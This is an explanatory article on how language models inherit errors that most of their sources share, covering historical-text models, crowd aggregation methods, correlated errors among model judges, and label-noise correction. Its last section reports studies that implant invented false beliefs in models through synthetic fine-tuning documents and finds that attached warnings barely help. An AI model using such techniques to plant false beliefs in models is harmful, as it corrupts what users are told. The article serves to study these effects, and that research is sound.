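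The public version affects what people believe. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict how it would judge various moral situations. Compared with GPT-5.5 users, talkie users became less inclined to think that people were more moral in the past. This may have made their view more accurate, but the researchers warn that talking to a historical model doesn't establish what people of its period believed.

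### Inherited errors and weak models

Historical models also make many mistakes that are unrelated to the period of their training text. On easy school science questions, talkie answered 55.8% correctly, TypewriterLM 43.3% and GPT-1900 36.7%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model only slightly larger than GPT-1900, scored 77.4%. People in 1900 could presumably have answered many of these questions, so a low score is weak evidence of old beliefs.

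Modern wording causes some of the difficulty. Luo and colleagues took everyday questions about subjects such as cooking and fishing and rewrote them in old-fashioned prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

Comparing talkie with its twin gives better evidence about the effect of the training text. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia published in 1897, and the correct answer nearly always comes from a text of the period. The researchers checked whether a model gave that answer a higher probability than several unsuitable ones.

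| Model | Filling gaps in old texts | Writing from a given point of view | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, pretraining only | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| talkie, after conversational training | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
| Modern twin, pretraining only | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |

The twin has the same design as talkie, so talkie's advantage must come from its training text. Old text made period answers more probable, as one would expect if pretraining reproduces its sources. However, many facts in an 1897 encyclopedia are still true, so the ten-point gap in knowledge does not measure how often talkie inherited errors. The fall from 44.0% to 25.1% after conversational training could mean that modern influence displaced some of talkie's period knowledge, or only that the training changed how talkie assigns probability to short answers.

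When the models wrote their own answers, commercial models did better than the historical ones. A capable modern model can describe an old belief without having learned it as true, so a convincing imitation of a Victorian doctor doesn't show that the model would make the doctor's mistakes when asked a direct question.

A more direct test would use claims that experts accepted at the cutoff and later rejected. Suitable claims for talkie include the human chromosome number and the electron's charge, which Raymond Birge put about 0.7% too low in 1929. If talkie gave 48 chromosomes more probability than 44, 46 or 50, and its twin gave 46 the most, talkie would probably have inherited the error from its training text. If talkie spread its probability evenly across the four numbers, its training data might have contained too little about chromosomes, or the relevant text might have been badly transcribed.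 If talkie gave 46 the most probability, researchers would have to rule out leakage before attributing the result to Painter's remark.

### The general relativity test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test in IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), a conversation at the Indian Institute of Science. He suggested training an AI system with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He regarded this as a test of full human-level intelligence, and in February 2026 he thought AI was still a few years from passing it.

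In 1911 nearly all physicists accepted Newton's law of gravity, but some of the evidence against it was already in print. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1907 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough region. The training data of a model with a 1911 cutoff could include both, along with far more text that treated Newton's law as correct. To arrive at general relativity, the model would have to give the anomaly more weight than its frequency in the text suggests, and then invent a theory that explained it.

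*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes Machina Mirabilis, the GPT-1900 project, as a recent attempt at this kind of test. GPT-1900's starting point was harder in one respect, because its training text also predates special relativity and quantum theory. After pretraining the model, its developer trained it further on physics texts, fine-tuned it on physics examples, and then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. According to the Hugging Face model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the prompts presented evidence such as the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the spectrum of light from hot objects, and radioactive decay. The model had to work out why 19th-century physics couldn't explain this evidence.

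This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics test, and a later version did better, according to the card. A model can score well on this test without discovering anything, because the prompts supply the observations that turned out to matter and present them as contradictions. Physicists in 1900 had to pick these observations out from many other unexplained results, most of which didn't overturn anything.

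The rewards also bring in later knowledge, because the person or modern model grading the answers has to decide which ideas deserve credit. Suppose a grader gives higher marks to answers that say energy comes in separate packets. After enough attempts, the model may learn to say this about any puzzling experiment, whether or not it follows from the evidence. The model would then have learned a 20th-century conclusion from the rewards, despite never being trained on 20th-century text.

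The score may overstate the model's ability. According to the card, the developer chose the training step with the highest test score, which tends to select for luck as well as real improvement. The card also says the model should be expected to do well only on physics prompts. A fairer test would use new problems from a different area of physics and include some that 19th-century theory can explain, so that a model couldn't score well by always rejecting that theory.

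Levine and colleagues also tested talkie on computer programming, without such rewards. They showed it example programs in Python, a language invented decades after talkie's cutoff, and asked it to write new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved some, but every correct program was either a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, they gave it a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is generalisation beyond its sources, but far short of a new theory of gravity.

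Failures by models this small are weak evidence about what a larger one could do, especially now that frontier models have settled open mathematical problems. But old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, but a 1911 cutoff would leave less.

Developers could get more text by using modern writing with general relativity removed, but they would have to find every passage that depends on it, including those that never name it. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also suggests testing whether AI systems can find simple theories to explain artificial worlds with hidden laws. If the designers invented new laws for each test, no earlier text could reveal them.

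## Detecting an error that most sources share

Researchers can check a historical model's answers against the correct ones that later work established. They have no such answers for the errors that people share today, so they can't tell from agreement alone whether a widely shared belief is true.

Suppose that five sources answer 1,000 true-or-false questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the correct answer to every question were reversed, the same responses would be wrong 80% of the time, so no one can distinguish the two cases from the responses alone. A method without ground truth therefore has to assume something about the sources, usually that most of them are right more often than not and that their errors are independent. A shared error violates the second assumption and, on the questions it affects, often the first as well.

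### Estimating error rates without knowing the answers

A widely used method of this kind comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it to estimate how often the people who compile patients' records make mistakes, even when nobody knows a patient's true response. Developers now use it to combine labels from crowdworkers.

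The method starts with a rough guess at each answer, such as the share of sources that gave it. It then alternates between two steps, which also appear in the documentation for a software version, Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*:

1. Treat the current guesses as the truth, and estimate how often each source gives each answer when a particular answer is true.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each question.

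In the second step, the probability that c is the true answer is proportional to

p(c) × e₁(y₁, c) × e₂(y₂, c) × …

where p(c) is how common c is among the true answers, and e₁(y₁, c) is the estimated probability that source 1 would give the answer it gave, y₁, if c were true. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

When errors are independent, weighting sources by their accuracy can beat a majority vote. On a true-or-false question, a source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 9, while a source that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by only 1.5. One 90% source therefore outweighs five 60% sources, because 1.5⁵ is about 7.6.

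But multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the errors are independent. Suppose that five sources answer 100 true-or-false questions, and all five are right on 80 of them. On the other 20, four sources share a misconception and only the fifth, a specialist, is right. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that each source has a single error rate.

| | Actual accuracy | Estimate after one round | Final estimate |
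|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four who share the misconception | 80% | 96% | 100% |
| The specialist | 100% | 84% | 80% |

After one round, the odds in favour of the misconception are (0.96/0.04)⁴ × (0.16/0.84), or about 63,000 to 1. A majority vote would have got the same 20 questions wrong, but the four-to-one split would have been visible. Dawid–Skene turns that split into near-certainty about the wrong answer and ranks the only fully reliable source last. It assumes that errors are independent, in which case four sources that were each wrong 20% of the time would all be wrong together on only 0.16% of questions, so a lone mistake by the specialist appears far more likely.

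This also happens with real models. Two judges can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes, so the lower of their error rates is a ceiling on their shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had up to 15 language models judge claims from four datasets and used Dawid–Skene to estimate this ceiling for each pair of models. In 132 of 379 comparisons, the two models actually shared more errors than the estimated ceiling. For claims about whether a film review was positive, this happened in 51 of 78 comparisons.

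Some researchers use the majority answer as the truth. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) proposes doing this for text classification, using the majority answer of eleven language models, and estimates each model's skill by how often it agrees with the majority. In one task with 14 categories, the top models scored between 99.4% and 99.6%. A model that avoided a mistake the other ten made would get a lower score for it.

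Weighting votes by estimated accuracy can help a little. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) estimated the accuracy of four models from their pattern of agreement and gave the more accurate ones more weight. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, this raised accuracy from the 89.3% of a majority vote to 90.4%. On the 13,886 questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, accuracy rose from 17.2% to only 24.8%, probably because the weights settled some close votes in favour of the better models.

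### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Researchers can sometimes find the right answer even when most people are wrong by also asking each person to predict how others will answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, perhaps because they know it as a large, historic city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 60% of people say yes, and that 90% would say yes if Philadelphia really were the capital. People know these two figures but not which situation they are in, so their predictions of the yes vote fall between 60% and 90%. If the average prediction is 80%, people expect a no vote of 20%. The actual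 no vote is 40%, so the rule selects no.

Weighting votes by confidence can't replace these predictions. Prelec and colleagues show this with two imaginary crowds that have identical votes and confidence but different right answers. The second crowd is asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
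| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes vote that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Yes vote that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The Philadelphia figures follow from Bayes' rule. In that crowd, common knowledge favours yes by 7 to 5. If Philadelphia were the capital, 20 people in 21 would vote yes, and if not, two in three would. The confidence of a yes voter is then

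(7/12 × 20/21)/(7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3.

A yes voter expects 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7, or 86%, of the crowd to vote yes. The same calculation gives 5/7, or 71%, for a no voter. Since two-thirds of the crowd vote yes, the average prediction is 17/21, or 81%, well above the actual 67%.

The rule works because the right answer gets a larger share of the vote when it is true than it would if it were false. Each person's prediction is a mixture of those two shares, so the average prediction for the right answer is lower than its actual share. Prelec and colleagues prove this for questions with two possible answers and a very large crowd. They assume that people share the same background knowledge, have independent private evidence, know how the votes would split if each answer were true, and reason correctly. At least some people must also vote for the wrong answer, because if everyone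 expects a unanimous vote, the actual share can't exceed the prediction. With more than two answers, several can get more votes than predicted, so the rule needs a longer calculation that compares what each group of voters predicts about the others.

Some departures from these assumptions do little harm. For example, people who find the prediction too hard may guess 50%, which moves the result towards the majority answer. Missing evidence is more serious, because the rule finds the answer that best fits what the crowd knows. Nearly every biologist in 1950 would have said that humans have 48 chromosomes and expected colleagues to say the same. If 98% had said 48 and the average prediction had been 99%, the rule would have selected the alternative because of the other 2%, who might have been well informed or careless.

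Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 items across seven studies, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors by 48% on questions about state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. In another study, art professionals guessed whether 20th-century artworks were worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of answering correctly, but the majority of the panel was correct only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once per person. The rule corrected for this by lowering the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

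These gains don't show how much the rule would help with ordinary questions. For the capitals test, the researchers asked whether each state's most populous city was its capital, which tends to produce the Philadelphia mistake. They also chose the general knowledge questions so that the majority answer in earlier trials had been wrong for about half of them.

Results with language models have so far been less encouraging. Ai and colleagues simulated four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on questions with two options. The surprisingly popular rule was right 79.9% of the time and a majority vote 85.1%. Ai and colleagues suggest that language models have fewer of the systematic biases that the rule corrects, but the errors in the simulation were independent, so there was no shared error to correct. They also calculated the predictions from how often the models agreed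 across all the questions, rather than asking for a prediction about each one, so the rule couldn't use a model's knowledge that most people get a particular question wrong.

Their alternative, "inverse surprising popularity", was right 90.5% of the time in the same simulation, but it could make a shared error worse. In their example, two models are always right and two guess between two options. When both guessers are wrong, each answer gets two votes. Under the original rule, the expected vote for the right answer is 2.33, because the two accurate models always agree. The actual vote is lower, so the rule selects the wrong answer. Under the inverse rule, the expected vote is 1.67, so the rule selects the right answer. But if the two models that always agree were always wrong instead, the calculation would be the same, and the inverse rule would select their wrong answer.

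*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) uses another variant of the surprisingly popular rule to combine marks from three language models. It treats the results as exploratory because the variant differs from the original rule.

### Models that check other models

Many developers have one language model check another's answers, or take a vote among several. Both methods are less useful when the models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by counting how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most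 questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often when they were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when different companies built them. The questions may explain part of this, because accurate models answer the easy ones correctly, and the ones they miss may have one especially tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, since two accurate models that both gave the right answer would seem to share an error.

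When one model grades another, the mistakes they share distort the score. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions, the other model is right on 60%, and both are right on 55%. Both are then wrong on 15%. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, the judge marks that 9% of answers correct along with the 55%, and the model scores 64% instead of 60%. Kim and colleagues found that judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks down correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself.

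Voting among models can't reliably correct errors that most of them share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The most common answer among the models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

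The 15 models scored 74.6% on average, and voting beat 11 of them. Voting also did not need an answer key, which was required to identify the best model. But if the models' errors had been independent, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively "know" the answers. Random guessing would produce about the same figure, because each question had four options and at least one of 15 random guesses would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

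Some failures in this test had causes other than misconceptions. Some of the hardest questions referred to a document that the researchers hadn't supplied, or to a court ruling from after the models' training. One had a self-contradictory answer option, "thirty percent (10%)".

A single model's agreement with itself is also weak evidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used data from 53 students who asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models the same difficult questions 50 times each. On graduate-level science questions where at least 80% of the largest model's answers agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. On 28% of all the science questions, that model gave a confident wrong answer to every student who tried it, although the students wrote their own prompts. Newer models would do much better on these questions. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy in every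 condition Ding tested, but not strongly enough to justify accepting an answer on agreement alone.

Agreement between models can still be a good check when their errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that choosing the answer most models agree on can work better than a process reward model, which is trained to grade the steps of a solution. Its analysis identifies low correlation between the models' errors as the decisive condition.

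### How often two judges accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana use the term false agreement for the event that two judges both accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors on those claims. The rate of false agreement is then

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If one judge accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, they will both accept 0.5% if their errors are independent. With a ρ of 0.3, this rises to about 2.5%. The overlap can't exceed 5%, at which point the other judge catches none of the better judge's errors.

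Making the judges more accurate can help more than making their errors less correlated. If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation ρ of 0.3, both will accept 8.8% of false claims. Reducing ρ to 0.2 lowers this to 7.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.3 and reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.1%.

This helps to explain why pairing models from different families reduced false agreement so little. Across 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. False agreement fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with a second way of reading the models, it was slightly higher across families. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more by measuring a particular pair than by checking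 who built the models.

Those figures come from probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. A model's internal activity can contain information that its answer leaves out, so two models might share fewer errors internally than in their written answers. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with written answers after adjusting the answers so that both had the same proportion of "yes". False agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes. The probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers (0.28 compared with 0.25).

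The comparison gives the probes an advantage, because the researchers trained them on labelled claims and gave the models no such help with their answers. That training also limits how well probes can detect human misconceptions, since a probe can learn a mistake that the people labelling the claims share.

### Judges that contradict themselves

Calculating any of these rates requires ground truth about which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without it. They give each judge two claims, exactly one of which must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A judge that accepts both must have made a mistake, even if nobody knows which claim is false. If two judges each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim.

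Suppose two judges consider 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those ten, they also accept the true claim. The rate of false agreement is 10%, but the contradictions alone prove only that it is at least 6%. In the other four pairs, they accept the false claim and reject the true one. Those answers are consistent, so they can't be distinguished from correct answers without ground truth.

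Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled answers can't raise this lower bound without further assumptions. The only upper bound on the rate of false agreement is the share of pairs in which both judges accept the same claim. If they did so in 90 of the 100 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 90%.

The next table shows how much of the false agreement the lower bound detected in each dataset. The middle column corrects for the models' tendency to answer "yes" too often.

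| Type of claim | Models' answers | Answers, adjusted for the tendency to say "yes" | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts and comparisons | 98% | 78% | 77% |
| Answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage | 74% | 33% | 5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 71% | 30% | 21% |
| Whether a film review is positive | 85% | 45% | 34% |

The high figures in the first column therefore partly reflect models that accept almost anything. For probes on the questions about passages, both probes got the pair exactly the wrong way round in 73% of shared errors. This was partly because the probes had been trained on both claims in each pair, which pushes them towards consistent answers. When the researchers trained them on only one claim from each pair, the bound caught 20% of shared errors, up from 5%.

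The bound is likely to be weakest for widespread misconceptions, because people and models tend to be consistent about them. A biologist who thought that humans have 48 chromosomes would have rejected the claim that they don't and would have said that humans have 24 pairs, so neither question would have exposed the mistake.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to pick out the false claims among those that two probes both accepted. The simplest method ranked the claims by how close the less confident probe came to rejecting them. Among the 10% of claims ranked most suspicious, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the claims both probes accepted. The ranking saves a reviewer time, but it depends on the probes being less confident when they are wrong, which may not be true for a misconception that appears in thousands of documents.

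A detector trained on labelled examples of shared errors did well on the kind of claim it had learned from, but worse on new datasets. One version's score fell from 0.82 to about 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Looking at both models together didn't help, as a detector that used only the better model's internal activity did slightly better, and a good ordinary truth probe did better still.

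### Contradictions between documents

Documents can contradict one another even when each is consistent by itself. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a system called CLAIRE to find such contradictions in English Wikipedia. It takes a factual statement, searches the encyclopedia for related passages, and works out whether similar names refer to the same person or thing. A language model then scores how likely a passage is to contradict the statement, and a person checks the result.

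One Wikipedia article reports that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dated the title to 1492, the year he was born. An ordinary fact-checking program might stop at the first passage it found and mark a claim as supported.

CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen statements, and people confirmed contradictions in 23 of them. From this, the researchers estimate that about 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. The true figure is probably higher, since the system may have missed some. They also examined FEVEROUS, a dataset for testing fact-checking programs. Wikipedia contradicted 7.3% of the claims marked as supported, so some of the dataset's "correct" answers depended on which article the labellers had used.

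The system is more useful for helping editors than for judging statements without them. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with it than with search engines and other tools of their choice. On a harder set of statements, the best automatic version scored 75.1% on the ranking scale, where chance is 50%.

The 3.3% measures contradictions, so it doesn't estimate how often Wikipedia's editors share an error. If every relevant article made the same mistake, there would be no contradiction to find. In a larger collection of contradictions that Semnani and colleagues assembled, 55% were disagreements about numbers, and in 42% of those the numbers differed by one, often in a date. These look mostly like random slips.

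When a contradiction involves a widely shared error, counting the passages on each side would favour the wrong one. A search of the papers Greenberg traced on β amyloid and muscle disease could have matched the six with contrary data against the many that treated the claim as established. Someone would then have had to read the original experiments, because the contradiction alone doesn't show which side is right. Semnani and colleagues likewise intend their system to send editors back to the original sources.

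### Which shared errors leave a trace

A collection of text can reveal a shared error only if it contains something that would be unlikely if the majority were right. An informed minority can provide such evidence, especially if its members know that most people disagree with them. A survey can ask people to predict others' answers, but most text contains no such predictions. A writer who uses a phrase like "contrary to popular belief" does, in effect, give an answer and predict that most people would give a different one. Researchers could look for claims that often follow such phrases, although people who promote false claims about vaccines may use them too.

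An error can also conflict with other recorded measurements. A search that compared numbers could have found the conflict between Millikan's value for the charge of the electron and the later X-ray values. Finding the error in the old estimate of gut bacteria would have taken a calculation as well as a comparison.

Copying can leave different signs, such as hundreds of papers citing the same few experiments, or measurements agreeing more closely than expected from their error bars, as those of the speed of light did. These patterns suggest that the sources are not independent and that there is less evidence than there appears to be, but a claim can be true even if every source copied it from one place.

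A shared error leaves no trace in the text when every source gives the same answer, the answer fits everything else in the text, and nobody has recorded an observation against it. Sometimes people have made such an observation but dismissed it, like the students who couldn't find the tongue's supposed taste regions and blamed their own technique. If they wrote nothing down, comparing more textbooks or adding more models to a vote can't recover what they noticed. Someone has to test the claim again independently of the sources, such as by experiment or proof.

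## Correcting the data or the training

Even after someone has tested a widely shared claim and shown that it is false, developers still have to get that result into a model whose training data mostly repeats the claim. Sometimes they can switch to a better label, as the manufacturer of the health-care algorithm did. Otherwise they can adjust the training loss (the score that training minimises), change the text, add warnings to it, or rely on a capable model to do better than the people or models that labelled its data.

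### Adjusting the loss for known error rates

A developer who knows raters' error rates can correct for the errors without knowing which labels are wrong. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) showed how to do this for two classes. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini et al., 2017) applied the idea to neural networks and any number of classes.

Suppose that raters label claims as true or false, with these error rates:

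| | Labelled "true" | Labelled "false" |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 90% | 10% |
| False claims | 30% | 70% |

This table is the noise matrix. Given 600 true claims and 400 false ones, the raters will label about 660 as true (540 + 120). Someone who knows only the matrix and the labels can calculate the real number of true claims as (660 − 0.3 × 1,000)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 600.

The same reasoning works for the loss. Let L_T be the model's loss on a claim if the claim is true, and L_F its loss if the claim is false. Ordinary training uses L_T whenever the label is "true". The corrected loss is

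(0.7 L_T − 0.1 L_F)/0.6 for a claim labelled "true", and

(0.9 L_F − 0.3 L_T)/0.6 for a claim labelled "false".

Raters give a true claim the first label 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Averaging the two labels' losses in those proportions cancels the L_F terms and leaves exactly L_T, the loss a correct label would have given. The same happens for false claims, so with enough labels the errors no longer bias the training.

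Patrini and colleagues also describe a version that converts the model's predictions instead. If the model gives a claim probability p of being true, the predicted probability that a rater labels it "true" is 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.6p. Training fits this converted probability to the labels. If raters label a certain kind of claim "true" 84% of the time, the model learns to output a p of 0.9.

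Both versions fail on a shared error if the matrix contains only average rates. Suppose that 120 of the 400 false claims repeat a myth that every rater believes, and that the raters label the other 280 correctly. They still mislabel 30% of false claims, so that row of the matrix doesn't change. But they label the myth "true" every time, and to match those labels, 0.3 + 0.6p would have to equal 1, which would make p about 1.17. Since p can't exceed 1, training pushes it to 1, and the corrected model rates the myth as certainly true.

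Using a separate matrix for the myth doesn't help either. If raters would call this claim true whether or not it was, their error rate is 0% when it is true and 100% when it is false. The correction divides by one minus the sum of the two error rates, which was 0.6 in the example but is zero here. The labels would be the same either way, so no formula can use them to determine whether the claim is true.

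The error rates also have to be estimated. Patrini and colleagues estimate them from the noisy labels, assuming that the examples a first model classifies most confidently belong to the class it chose. A popular myth could easily be among those examples. The alternative is to use a trusted sample, for which someone has established the right answers independently. If raters mislabelled 30 of 100 false claims in the sample, their estimated error rate is 30%, give or take about nine percentage points. But if only one claim in 1,000 repeats a particular myth, a random sample of 100 claims has about a 10% chance of including it.

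More raters can't replace the trusted sample. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that disagreements among supervisors (the people or models that supply labels) don't reveal an error that all of them share. They describe two worlds in which each of two supervisors gives the same answers in both. The best weights for the supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and the reverse in the other, and only correct labels can distinguish the two worlds. Li and Cai find that the number of correct labels needed to choose good weights depends on how much the supervisors' answers leave unresolved, not on the complexity of the model being trained. Their proofs cover numerical predictions by fairly simple learners.

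### Removing text or changing its weight

Pretraining text has no labels to adjust in this way, but a developer can change its proportions. If 900 passages put the ratio of bacteria to human cells at ten to one and 100 give the correct ratio, a developer could make the two equally common by removing 800 of the wrong passages or by including each correct one nine times. The survey *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the second approach, in which developers repeat documents from the most reliable sources, but this works only if those sources are right.

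Removing text on a large scale is feasible. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a blocklist to remove 8.4% of the pretraining documents, to keep out knowledge of dangerous biology, and then trained models from scratch. The researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little. But errors are harder to find than topics. A blocklist that caught the phrase "ten times more bacteria than human cells" would also catch articles explaining why the figure is wrong.

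A model that has never encountered an error may also be worse at recognising it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that heavy filtering for toxic language made models less likely to produce it but worse at identifying it. If false claims work the same way, a model trained without the old bacteria figure might fail to correct a user who repeats it. In the same study, filtering for general quality improved both toxicity detection and overall performance.

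More recent results weaken the case for filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that large models with enough training tolerate low-quality text and even benefit from it. This applies when developers have plenty of computing power but not much text. The finding also concerns low-quality text in general, which need not repeat the same false claim. Unlike garbled advertising, a well-written article containing a popular myth gives the model a wrong answer to learn in place of the right one.

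Adding good text may matter more than removing bad text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added documents that showed AI systems behaving well, then tested whether also filtering out other discussion of AI helped. The paper concluded that the marginal improvements from filtering did not justify the complexity or the risk of losing useful data. The tests measured how models behaved, not whether they had learned false claims, so the result may not hold for factual errors.

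### Marking text by source

Developers can also keep all the text and mark where each document came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They trained the model to predict the document's text but not the website's name. They left the name out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it.

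A model with 1.6 billion parameters did as well on average after 160 billion tokens of this training as an ordinary one did after 240 billion. It scored 38.5% on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, compared with 35.2% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. The difference is only about 27 questions, and the researchers trained each model once. The ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens scored 37.8%, so the marks may have had no special effect on misconceptions.

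The marks also let a user choose what kind of source the model imitates. On a common-sense test, the model answered 60.9% of questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Scrambled web addresses worked as marks too. Gao and colleagues conclude that marks help mainly by grouping documents from the same source, so nobody has to rate the sources in advance.

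The detail in the marks seems to matter. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that web addresses sped up training, while topic labels and quality scores did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) finds that quality scores do help if they are fine-grained. If detail does matter, marking documents only as "reliable" or "unreliable" may achieve little.

Marks can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested them on artificial languages and found that models trained with marks were worse than models trained without them at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, but better with longer prompts. The weakness on short prompts could be a serious drawback because many users ask short questions.

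Marking the source of each text helps with a shared error only if some sources are right more often than others. If microbiology journals repeat a myth as often as health websites do, choosing one over the other will not avoid it.

### Warnings that models ignore

Models can learn a false claim from a document even when a warning is attached. This is a drawback of adding warnings to false text instead of deleting it, though warnings seem gentler because the text stays available and readers can see what is wrong with it.

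Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on thousands of invented documents that presented a false claim as true. In one test they began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and that its purpose was to make models believe something false. The notice reduced belief in blatantly false claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked directly, the models easily identified such documents as untrustworthy.

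Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tried much stronger warnings. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level programming textbook. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true, then added several sentences at the start and end saying that the claim was false and that nobody should believe it. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on the documents for each claim and asked each copy 50 questions, some indirect. The table shows how often the answers treated the claim as true.

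| Training documents | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Documents presenting the claim as true | 92.4% |
| The same documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| The same documents with warnings and the correct facts | 39.9% |
| Documents that deny the claim within the sentence | 0% and 7% (two claims tested) |

The warnings made almost no difference, even when the researchers repeated them before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. When they put the marked documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the belief rate was only 15.3%. So the model could take the warnings into account, but fine-tuning still taught it the claim. The same thing happened with other models, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5.

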